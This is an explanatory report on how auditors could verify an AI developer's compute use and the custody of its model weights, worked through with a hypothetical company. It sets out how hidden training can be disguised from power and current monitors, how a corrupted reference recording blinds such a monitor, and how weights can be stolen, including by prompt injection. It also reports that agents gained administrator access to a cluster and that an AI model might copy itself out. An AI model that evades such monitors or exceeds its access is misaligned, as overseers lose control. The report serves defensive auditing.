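Developers have good reasons to keep these records private. If a rival learned that Larkfield had put 40,000 chips on one job since March, it could estimate the size of the next model and perhaps its launch date. High utilisation is also a competitive advantage that depends on confidential engineering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

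The main reply is that an auditor can check totals without learning the company's methods. Larkfield can give each job a code number and disclose only its dates, chip-hours, category and approval. The auditor can add up the hours without knowing the model's design, its training data or the techniques that made it efficient. The published report can then be a single sentence stating that unexplained use was too small for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Overall capacity is also often less secret than developers suggest. For example, Anthropic's prospectus already told investors how much the company had promised to pay each of its main cloud providers.

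This reply works well for the total but less well for what each job did. If a job is listed only by a code number and the word "experiment", the auditor can't tell whether it was part of a hidden model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers that the amount of compute, and how it is split between training and use, can be verified now or soon, but a developer that wanted to cheat could mislabel a job. For the few largest jobs, the auditor needs to see the settings and some of the code. Larkfield can show these on its own premises to one or two specialists who do no work for its rivals.

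A developer that refuses even this can still have an audit at a lower assurance level, where Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take claims about compute largely on trust. In that case, Larkfield's auditor should report only that the company said there were no hidden runs.

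## Checking compute claims with physical and cryptographic evidence

Larkfield's account of its computing depends on a scheduler log that its engineers could have edited and on bills from cloud providers that may own shares in the company. An auditor who distrusts both needs evidence that Larkfield's staff could not easily fake. The auditor can repeat part of the computation, collect signed records from the hardware, or measure the chips from outside.

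*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts evidence for checking compute claims into six layers, each meant to work even if the others fail. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network that connects the chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The three that depend on people are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Larkfield's auditor can use all but the intelligence agencies. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

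The auditor has to establish that the declared jobs ran as Larkfield described them, and that the chips did nothing else.

### Repeating part of a training run

During training, a company regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained weights. An auditor can load one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

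The company must not know in advance which segments the auditor will pick. *SciCheck* (2026) achieves this with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. After each pass through the training data, the company publishes one hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. A random number generated after publication selects the segments to check, and the company can delete the other checkpoints to save storage. The auditor re-runs each selected segment and measures how far the result is from the company's, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the chain of checkpoints must start at the declared initial model and end at the delivered one.

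If Larkfield divides its new model's 150 million chip-hours of training into 10,000 equal segments, each takes 15,000 chip-hours, and repeating 60 of them takes 900,000. An auditor with 1,000 chips of the same speed would need about 37 days. If all 60 match, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that Larkfield faked less than 5 percent of the segments.

Larkfield could also join the records of two genuine runs and present them as one. The only false segment would be at the join, and a sample of 60 segments would include it 0.6 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment with checks that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Larkfield could instead write code that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in the data. The auditor can make this harder by inspecting the code and requiring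 random starting weights and a random data order. But a random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

The auditor needs computers that Larkfield cannot tamper with, and Larkfield needs to know that its weights will not leave them. One solution is a small cluster that the auditor supplies and operates, while Larkfield controls what leaves the cluster. Researchers have tested the defences against faked checkpoints only in limited experiments.

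Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites work in which a "hollow" model passed such a test for models in use while using little compute.

### Signed records from the chips

A chip can also be used to produce signed evidence of the work it ran, which is called attestation. A feature called secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software. That software can use a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement of which code and data produced a model. Anyone can check the signature, but forging it requires the key. A basic open-source version of attestation exists.

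The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the key. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Larkfield might also submit genuine statements for most jobs and delete the others, so the system software has to make it impossible to skip or discard a statement.

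*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes moving this task to a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both, and the second processor would read the data and instructions passing in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys. The processors could combine their records and sign a statement that a model used less than a set amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. The design would be open source so that both sides could inspect it.

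The processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping an unlicensed training run. Larkfield's auditor needs only the signed measurements and should leave enforcement to others.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions a prototype that relies on detailed power measurements. Early versions may have to be less secure.

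### Limiting and recording network traffic

Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to everything else.

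Suppose Larkfield did this with the chips that serve its customers. At 60 percent utilisation, a group of 128 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so it would need 41 years to reach 10²⁶. The auditor would have to inspect the cables but would not need to see any code. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment, but Larkfield could no longer switch those chips to training when demand was low. The method also doesn't prevent small training jobs, and better ways of training over slow connections would make it less effective.

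A network tap records traffic instead of restricting it. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced connections to accommodate them. The traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a sample. Baker and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to prove from such a sample that only the declared code ran.

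*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps where data enters and leaves the data centre. The taps would send the auditor a hash of every message. The auditor could later pick a hash and require the company to produce the original message at a secure facility. The facility would then check whether the declared model gave that reply. If Larkfield had misreported one message in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

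The device also rewrites message headers and evens out timing, so that nobody can use either to smuggle out information. Larkfield could watch the line to the auditor through an optical splitter to confirm that only hashes left. The company would have to store all the original messages for as long as the auditor might ask for them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps at the edge of the data centre would make it hard to send out the results of hidden work inside, though they would not stop the work itself.

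### What a power meter can reveal

A meter on the power supply only weakly limits how much hidden work a chip could have done. Every calculation uses energy, but the amount per operation varies widely. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the most energy-intensive operations and 0.79 for the least. A company could run its declared work efficiently and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

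Even if the auditor knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation might have taken anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a range of 1.09. A hidden 8-bit operation may take only 0.51. Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds the equivalent of 0.13 picojoules for every operation the chip could have done. If the declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the hidden work could be as much as:

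> (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16 times the chip's capacity

The answer can exceed 1 because the chip's capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast. The worst case is 42 percent because declaring less work provides less cover, while declaring more leaves less time for hidden work. A developer cheating in practice might not reach 1.16, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 0.41 of a chip's capacity.

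If the auditor re-runs the declared work to learn how much energy it needs, the limit falls to 0.34. But the auditor must also know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can establish independently. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle state, the limit falls to 0.059. If that figure applied to Larkfield's whole fleet, the meter could still miss up to 1.9 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, nearly twice what the auditor wants to rule out.

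A power meter may be better at recognising training than at measuring its size. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. This required at least two meter readings a second.

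The researchers tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per round was effective. The strongest version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of runs. The variation also made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same performance. At that rate, a run that would normally take 46 million of Larkfield's chip-hours would take 89 million, which would be much harder to leave out of the accounts. But a company could also smooth its power use with batteries, and the auditor would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

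### Kimpson's experiment

Other researchers have used examples to teach software to recognise AI training. The software in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) did this from a chip's electric current with 97 percent accuracy. The software in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98 percent using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the chips, but the auditor has to trust hardware that the company controls. Both systems were worse at detecting training disguised in some ways that their examples didn't include. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 percent for one disguise, but Gargiulo and Kulp found a second test that restored the rate in their own study to at least 98 percent.

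An auditor cannot collect examples of every way to disguise prohibited work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore fitted a model only to permitted work and treated anything different as suspicious. In the experiment, a probe around a supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current to one Nvidia H200 chip while the chip ran a small language model (168 million parameters).

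The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Training was prohibited, and Kimpson disguised it in five ways:

- alternating it with permitted work
- running it at the same time as permitted work
- making its timing irregular
- padding it
- lowering the chip's power limit

The model scored how unusual the current was in each five-second window. Separate recordings of permitted work determined the threshold for flagging a window. The model flagged every window in which training was disguised by running it alongside permitted work, and at least 99.9 percent of windows for each of the other disguises.

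Kimpson then used the model as a continuous monitor on a different day. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked suspicious. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation, though a test that short cannot rule out a rate of six an hour.

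The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson used only text generation as the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of idle time. An auditor would soon notice that mistake.

A corrupt recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. Detection of the best-disguised run fell from 100 percent to zero, and permitted work still raised no alarm. When training made up 7 percent of the recordings used to fit the model, the monitor missed an entire run of undisguised training.

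An honest error had a similar effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to fit the model but kept it in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. The auditor could have found this error by running known training, because the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of it. The same test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of corruption, after which the monitor still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training. A useful test therefore has to include training that closely resembles permitted work.

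Larkfield's auditor should watch the whole reference recording and make sure nobody can train a model during it. The recording should also span several days, because in a rougher check, references taken from about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged an average of 29 percent of text generation on other days.

### From one chip to a data centre

If a probe on each of Larkfield's 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the auditor would receive about 11,400 an hour. One probe per rack would reduce that number, but Kimpson did not test a probe on several chips at once.

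Larkfield also serves several models, and demand for them changes through the day. The auditor would need recordings of every kind of permitted work, and nobody knows how quickly that task grows. An alarm would show only that a chip had done something undeclared, which might be an engineer's physics simulation.

Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the monitor, whereas a real cheat could keep adjusting until the monitor stopped flagging the run. Scores for all types of work ranged from 0.39 to 0.71, and even without adapting, the best-disguised run came within only 0.017 of the highest plausible threshold. The study of data-centre power had to use simulated data because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. A developer could greatly help this research by letting outsiders record one real training run.

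| Method | What the auditor must trust | Cost to the developer | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating segments | Its own computers, and tests for faked checkpoints | Storing checkpoints; showing code and weights in a guarded facility | Limited experiments |
| Attestation by chips | The chip maker and the secret key | Low until someone finds a flaw, then possibly new chips | On sale, but probably breakable |
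| Guarantee processor | An open design, its supply chain and the enclosure | New or modified hardware | Prototype |
| Connection limits | Its inspection of the cables | Chips that cannot join large training runs | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Taps at the edge | The taps and the physical security of the site | Storing all traffic | Published design |
| Power and current sensors | The sensors and the reference recordings | Up to one sensor per chip; declaring all work | Tests on single chips, and simulations |

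### Checking one cluster

Suppose Larkfield has a cluster of 10,240 chips. It says that in April 8,192 of them served customers and 2,048 trained a new model. The auditor could combine the methods as follows:

1. **Inspect the site.** The auditor counts the chips, traces every cable and installs seals and cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.
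2. **Limit the connections.** Larkfield divides the 8,192 chips into 64 groups of 128. Each group could still perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in the month, enough for a small hidden training job.
3. **Measure the current.** Probes on randomly chosen chips in these groups look for such jobs. They might not notice if a secret model was generating text instead of the declared one.
4. **Challenge the traffic.** The auditor picks 3,200 hashed messages and checks that the declared model produced the replies. This covers text that left the building, but not what happened on the 2,048 training chips.
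5. **Repeat some training.** Sensors are of little help with those chips because they are supposed to be training. The auditor re-runs random segments and calculates that the declared job needed 1.3 million of the 1.47 million chip-hours available. The rest could have performed about 3.8 × 10²³ operations.
6. **Interview the staff.** The auditor asks technicians, separately, whether anyone moved a cable or ran extra jobs while the auditor was recording permitted work.

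If all the checks succeed, the auditor can report that no hidden run on this cluster in April exceeded about 4 × 10²³ operations. That would be far stronger than a statement based on Larkfield's log, but it would cover only a tenth of the company's chips for one month.

### Whether company audits need these tools

Much of this research concerns treaties between rival states. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-resourced government, which could order its engineers to keep quiet and build special equipment to deceive inspectors. Larkfield's managers would have to hide a large run from their own staff, cloud providers and financial auditors, and could face prosecution if they lied. An auditor with a limited budget will usually learn more from invoices and interviews than from a probe that measures electrical current. Sensors also risk revealing a model's design, because researchers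 have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic signals that chips give off.

This is a good reason to leave the tools out of a basic audit, but auditors need them at the highest assurance levels. An auditor who relies on logs the company could have forged cannot offer the "treaty-grade" confidence that Brundage and colleagues expect of AAL-4. Scher and Thiergart note that many of these methods would also work for domestic rules. A company is usually a weaker opponent than a state, so an imperfect version could be useful to a company's auditor years before it was good enough to verify a treaty.

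The auditors starting work under the White House accord don't need probes to measure electrical current this month, but Larkfield could let its auditor repeat a few segments of one training run and put sensors on a single rack. This would show how many false alarms a working data centre produces.

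## Auditing the custody of model weights

The auditor has accounted for Larkfield's computing power and so knows which models the company trained. Copies of each model's weights usually exist in several places. Custody means responsibility for, and control over, every copy for as long as it exists, so the auditor follows each one from when a training run saves it until someone destroys it.

### Finding every copy

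The auditor starts with Larkfield's register of weights, then looks for copies missing from it. RAND (2024) considered five settings in which developers have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. There may also be backups in any of these settings.

Training produces the most copies. If Larkfield saved a checkpoint every six hours during a 90-day run, it made 360 of them. The first few are almost worthless, but one from the last week may be nearly as good as the finished model. If the deletion log lists 341 checkpoints, 19 should remain, so a register that lists only 12 is missing seven.

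The auditor also scans the company's storage for copies of the weights. Comparing hashes will find exact duplicates, but a fine-tuned or compressed copy has a different hash, so the auditor also has to look for large files. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently, so a search for 2-terabyte files could miss a smaller copy that is still worth stealing.

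To find copies outside the company, the auditor asks each cloud provider for a list of the storage and automatic backups in Larkfield's accounts. The bank that runs a custom version is harder to check. Unless its contract allows an inspection, the auditor has to rely on the bank's own count of its copies, and should say so in the report.

Each entry in the finished register gives the copy's version, location, format, encryption key, creation date and planned deletion date. It also names one person as the owner, who approves access to the copy and arranges its deletion. If the owner is listed as "the platform team", each member can assume that somebody else still needs an old checkpoint and leave it in place. The auditor should interview a few owners to check that they know about their copies, because an owner who doesn't know a copy exists can't have been reviewing who has access to it.

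### Who and what can read the weights

The access list for Larkfield's main weight store names nine engineers. Four administrators can add themselves to the list, three people can restore a backup to a folder of their own, and six can edit the program that loads the weights for customers. If two people each belong to two of these groups, and everyone else belongs to only one, 20 people could access the weights.

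Auditors can easily overlook the people who can edit code that accesses the weights. RAND treats this code, and settings that affect the weights' security, as sensitive in their own right. Its report gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position. Someone could copy the whole model by running this code for every position, though a reviewer might think it harmless.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A company can avoid much of this dispute by having researchers run and fine-tune the model through restricted software that doesn't let them read the weights directly.

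AI agents need their own entries on the list. An agent may have its own account or use its user's, and the log should show whether the agent or the user opened a file. The auditor can give an agent an ordinary researcher's permissions and tell it to find and open any copy of the weights. An agent can try thousands of folders, including a badly protected one that a person might never find. The auditor should also check whether agents can create accounts or change permissions. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July 2026, so Larkfield can't dismiss the test as far-fetched.

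The auditor compares the personnel department's list of departed staff with the dates their accounts were closed. If 120 people left in six months, the auditor can easily check them all. But even after her account closes, a former employee may still know a shared password or hold a program's access key, and agents she started may still be running. The check can also miss staff who change teams, because they still work for the company and their old permissions look normal.

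The auditor should also look at what people copied before they left. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Closing his account on his last day would not have prevented the theft, because he had already copied the files.

### Testing logs and deletion

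Matching Larkfield's 412 logged accesses to approvals proves little if the log is incomplete. To check that it is complete, the auditor asks engineers to open the weights at agreed times by every known route, including the cloud provider's control panel, an emergency account and a restored backup. If opening the restored backup leaves no entry in the log, the true number of accesses is unknown. RAND's benchmark calls for logs that nobody can edit from the second security level up.

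Approvals can also be genuine but useless. Suppose two engineers account for 150 of the 412 accesses, and each always approves the other's requests within 20 seconds. They are following the two-person rule without checking anything. Larkfield could rotate the approvers, which would also make it harder for two people to conspire.

Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it is, and backups may survive. The auditor therefore picks several checkpoints that Larkfield says it has deleted and asks an engineer to recover them. Deletion is more reliable if each checkpoint is encrypted with its own key, because destroying the key makes every backup of that checkpoint unreadable, provided nobody saved a copy of the key. The auditor matches the serial numbers of disks that have left the building to destruction records. No test can prove that a customer kept no copy of the weights,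 though the customer can sign a statement that it deleted them.

These checks establish who could reach the weights. Whether that person could then send terabytes out of the company unnoticed needs a separate test.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, using published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against organisations. The last column of this table gives one suggested check for each group of methods.

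| Group | Methods | Example | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | How long security updates take |
| Misusing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Whether every login needs a hardware key |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | A backdoor in the login system | Who has reviewed the login and encryption software |
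| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Taking a less secure copy | The register of copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes the surrounding software run an attacker's code | Tests of that software |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off | Shielding and wiring |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in | Guards, locks and searches |
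| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery | Suppliers' security |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Bribery, extortion or placing a spy in a job | Vetting, and ways for staff to report an approach |

A company can't make up for weakness in one group with strength in another. For example, Larkfield might update its software every day and still have its weights stolen by an employee who needs money to pay off debts.

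Some of the methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states and other very capable attackers. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers could do, but much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

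### Five security levels

RAND's security levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login; a log of which account opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; controls on stray copies; hardware login keys |
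| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | A few central stores; no direct reading of weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that protects weights while a model runs; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

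Protection against insiders begins only at SL3. A company at SL2 might keep out a skilled hacker but lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND says its lists of measures are a guide, not a compliance standard. An auditor can therefore say with more confidence that a company falls short of a level than that it has reached one. The auditor can observe that a lock is missing but can only predict whether a foreign intelligence service would fail to break in.

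### Grading Larkfield

Suppose the auditor finds four copies of Larkfield's best model and compares each with RAND's benchmarks:

| Copy | What the auditor found | Highest level met |
|---|---|---|
| Main store | Restricted software, several approvals and two independent layers of security | SL3 |
| Research cluster | Researchers can read late checkpoints directly | SL2 |
| The bank's version | One administrator can open the files alone | SL2 |
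| Compressed copy on an engineer's workstation | Encrypted disk and multifactor login, but no server | SL1 |

Larkfield's grade for this model is SL1, even though the company spends nearly all its security budget on the main store, because a thief could steal a less protected copy instead.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the worst copy matters. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1 percent for each of the first three copies and 30 percent for the workstation, and that the four risks are independent:

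> chance of at least one theft = 1 − (0.99³ × 0.70) ≈ 32 percent

Halving the risk to the three better-protected copies would lower Larkfield's total risk only to 31 percent, while cutting the workstation's risk to 1 percent would lower the total to about 4 percent.

Adding layers of security lowers the risk of theft, while adding copies of the weights raises it, because a thief has to get through every layer but needs only one copy. If two layers each stop 90 percent of attackers independently, only 1 percent get through both. But if the same administrator password opens both, the second layer adds almost no protection. The auditor should look for such shared weaknesses before counting layers.

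Larkfield can reach SL2 in minutes by deleting the workstation copy. To reach SL3, it has to fix both the research cluster and the bank's copy. It could fairly ask the auditor to ignore a checkpoint from the first day of training, which would be of little use to a thief. The grade also needs a date, because an engineer could make another stray copy after the audit.

### Security certificates and NIST's overlays

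Many software companies have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and Larkfield may offer both as evidence. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over other matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for identifying and managing its security risks.

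Both can save the auditor time. A Type 2 report might show that Larkfield closed leavers' accounts promptly, and would list any exceptions the accountants found. But the company largely decides which systems the report covers. Larkfield's report might cover the chat assistant that customers buy but not the research cluster, and it may exclude controls that a cloud provider operates. The auditor should read the report's scope description before relying on the result.

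A reader can't tell from either document which attackers would fail to steal the weights. A company that lets 300 researchers read its weights could hold the same certificate as one that lets nobody read them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is developing more specific guidance for AI systems. It publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that government bodies use. An *overlay* adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by filling in details it leaves open and adding guidance. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes plans for five AI overlays, including one for developers. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". So far NIST has released a concept paper (August 2025) and an outline of the overlay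 for predictive AI (January 2026). The developer overlay is still a proposal, so an auditor can't use it as a criterion.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay for protecting weights against states, with 43 controls adapted from NIST's catalogue. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

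The standard is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. It requires the weights to be kept in *weight enclaves*, each inside a single building. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run there, so a researcher can't open an interactive coding session to experiment. Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave.

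A larger protected network surrounds the enclaves. Researchers and AI agents can use it to test new code in confined environments without direct access to the weights. It can link several sites through encrypted lines, but it doesn't connect to the internet or any other outside network, so Larkfield couldn't use it to run its public chat assistant. The design mainly suits a company that keeps its best model private to automate its own AI research.

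The first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The buildings follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secrets:

- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them.
- Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and a second shield surrounds the racks that hold the most sensitive models.
- People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.
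- Wireless devices stay outside, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

Chips take just as long, because developers need accelerators whose memory is inaccessible even to the computer that controls them, and manufacturers have to design in this protection before production. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

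Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Those at the highest level, the custodians, face interviews, close monitoring and a new check every 13 months. At least one custodian must take part in any operation on the weights that requires two approvals. But a private company can't investigate people as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough.

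An auditor should notice two gaps in the draft. First, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies its buildings, and the draft itself raises the question of whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Second, the draft classes the risk that an AI model might try to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to that risk to later versions.

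No auditor could award SL5 today, but Larkfield's auditor could check whether the company is preserving its ability to reach that level later. This would mean checking whether it has left room for shielded enclosures in the plans for its next data centre and whether it has asked for the necessary security features in its chip contracts.

### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier AI companies are broadly at SL3. No published audit confirms this, and an industry-wide estimate can't show whether a particular company has stray copies of its model weights.

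Outsiders reached other valuable systems in several break-ins in 2026. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reportedly on the day of its limited release. In July three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems and code. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

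None of the reports mentions anyone copying weights, so they don't disprove the SL3 estimate. But three researchers are a much weaker opponent than a criminal syndicate. If they could read internal code, an auditor should want direct evidence that the weight store was better protected than the code.

### The OpenAI allegations

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room used for executives' meetings and briefings for government officials. *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and that prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations.

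Prosecutors allege that an employee arrested after a listening device was found in an OpenAI conference room had asked a workplace tool where the company's leaders met. They also allege that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to get help building and hiding a recorder. The room had no camera when the device was planted, but one installed later allegedly filmed him looking behind the television. Staff also found a bag containing his wallet and a second, similar device, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

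The complaint does not allege spying. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said in a later filing that they might bring more serious charges and that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer for an AI project. His lawyer disputes the account and calls the alleged conduct out of character. By late November the engineer was free on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

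OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. An auditor would ask what the company based this statement on. An access log could support it if the log was complete, but an incomplete log might not have recorded improper access.

In November, a Reuters story in The Indian Express reported that OpenAI staff had warned about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. They complained that anyone with access to the main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments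 where researchers test models.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access rules, and that the main repository doesn't contain model weights. One person told Reuters that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

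The sources were anonymous, and some of what they described may be out of date, but most of their claims are easy to test. An auditor could log in as a junior engineer, see which projects are visible, and check the dates of the security reviews. The board's minutes would show whether directors heard the warnings and what they did about them.

### Secrets that don't fit in a safe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Model weights can take up terabytes, but someone can pass on an insight in a few lines of code or a short conversation, or learn it by glancing at a screen. A microphone in a meeting room could pick up the idea behind the next model, though it couldn't capture the weights.

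Their report adapts RAND's work on weights. It lists 44 ways to steal insights and sets out five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of an important method. The first two levels mostly require ordinary good security, and the third adds formal classification of secrets. At the top two, a company might have to restrict travel and remote work, move research into isolated buildings and seek government help.

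The framework leaves each company to decide which insights deserve protection. Suppose Larkfield has found a way to train models with 20 percent less computing power and wants to keep it secret. The auditor could ask who knows the whole method, then use an ordinary employee's account to search the code, chat channels and the company's AI assistant for it. The complexity of OpenAI's large repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

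Such a search can show that a secret is too widely available, but not that it is safe. Larkfield can list every disk that holds its weights, but it can't control what a former researcher remembers about how it trained them. The auditor's conclusion about insights will therefore always be weaker than the one about weights.

### The cost in speed

The usual objection to strong security is that it slows research. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Among RAND's experts, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to reduce productivity and collaboration. The SL5 standard could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because enclaves can't connect directly and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted disks.

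A rough calculation shows why a company might choose speed. Suppose Larkfield is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and SL5 would slow its research by 15 percent. After a year, it would have done only 10.2 months' work and lost 1.8 months of its lead. If a theft would cost it the whole six months, the security pays off only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by about:

> 1.8 ÷ 6 = 30 percentage points

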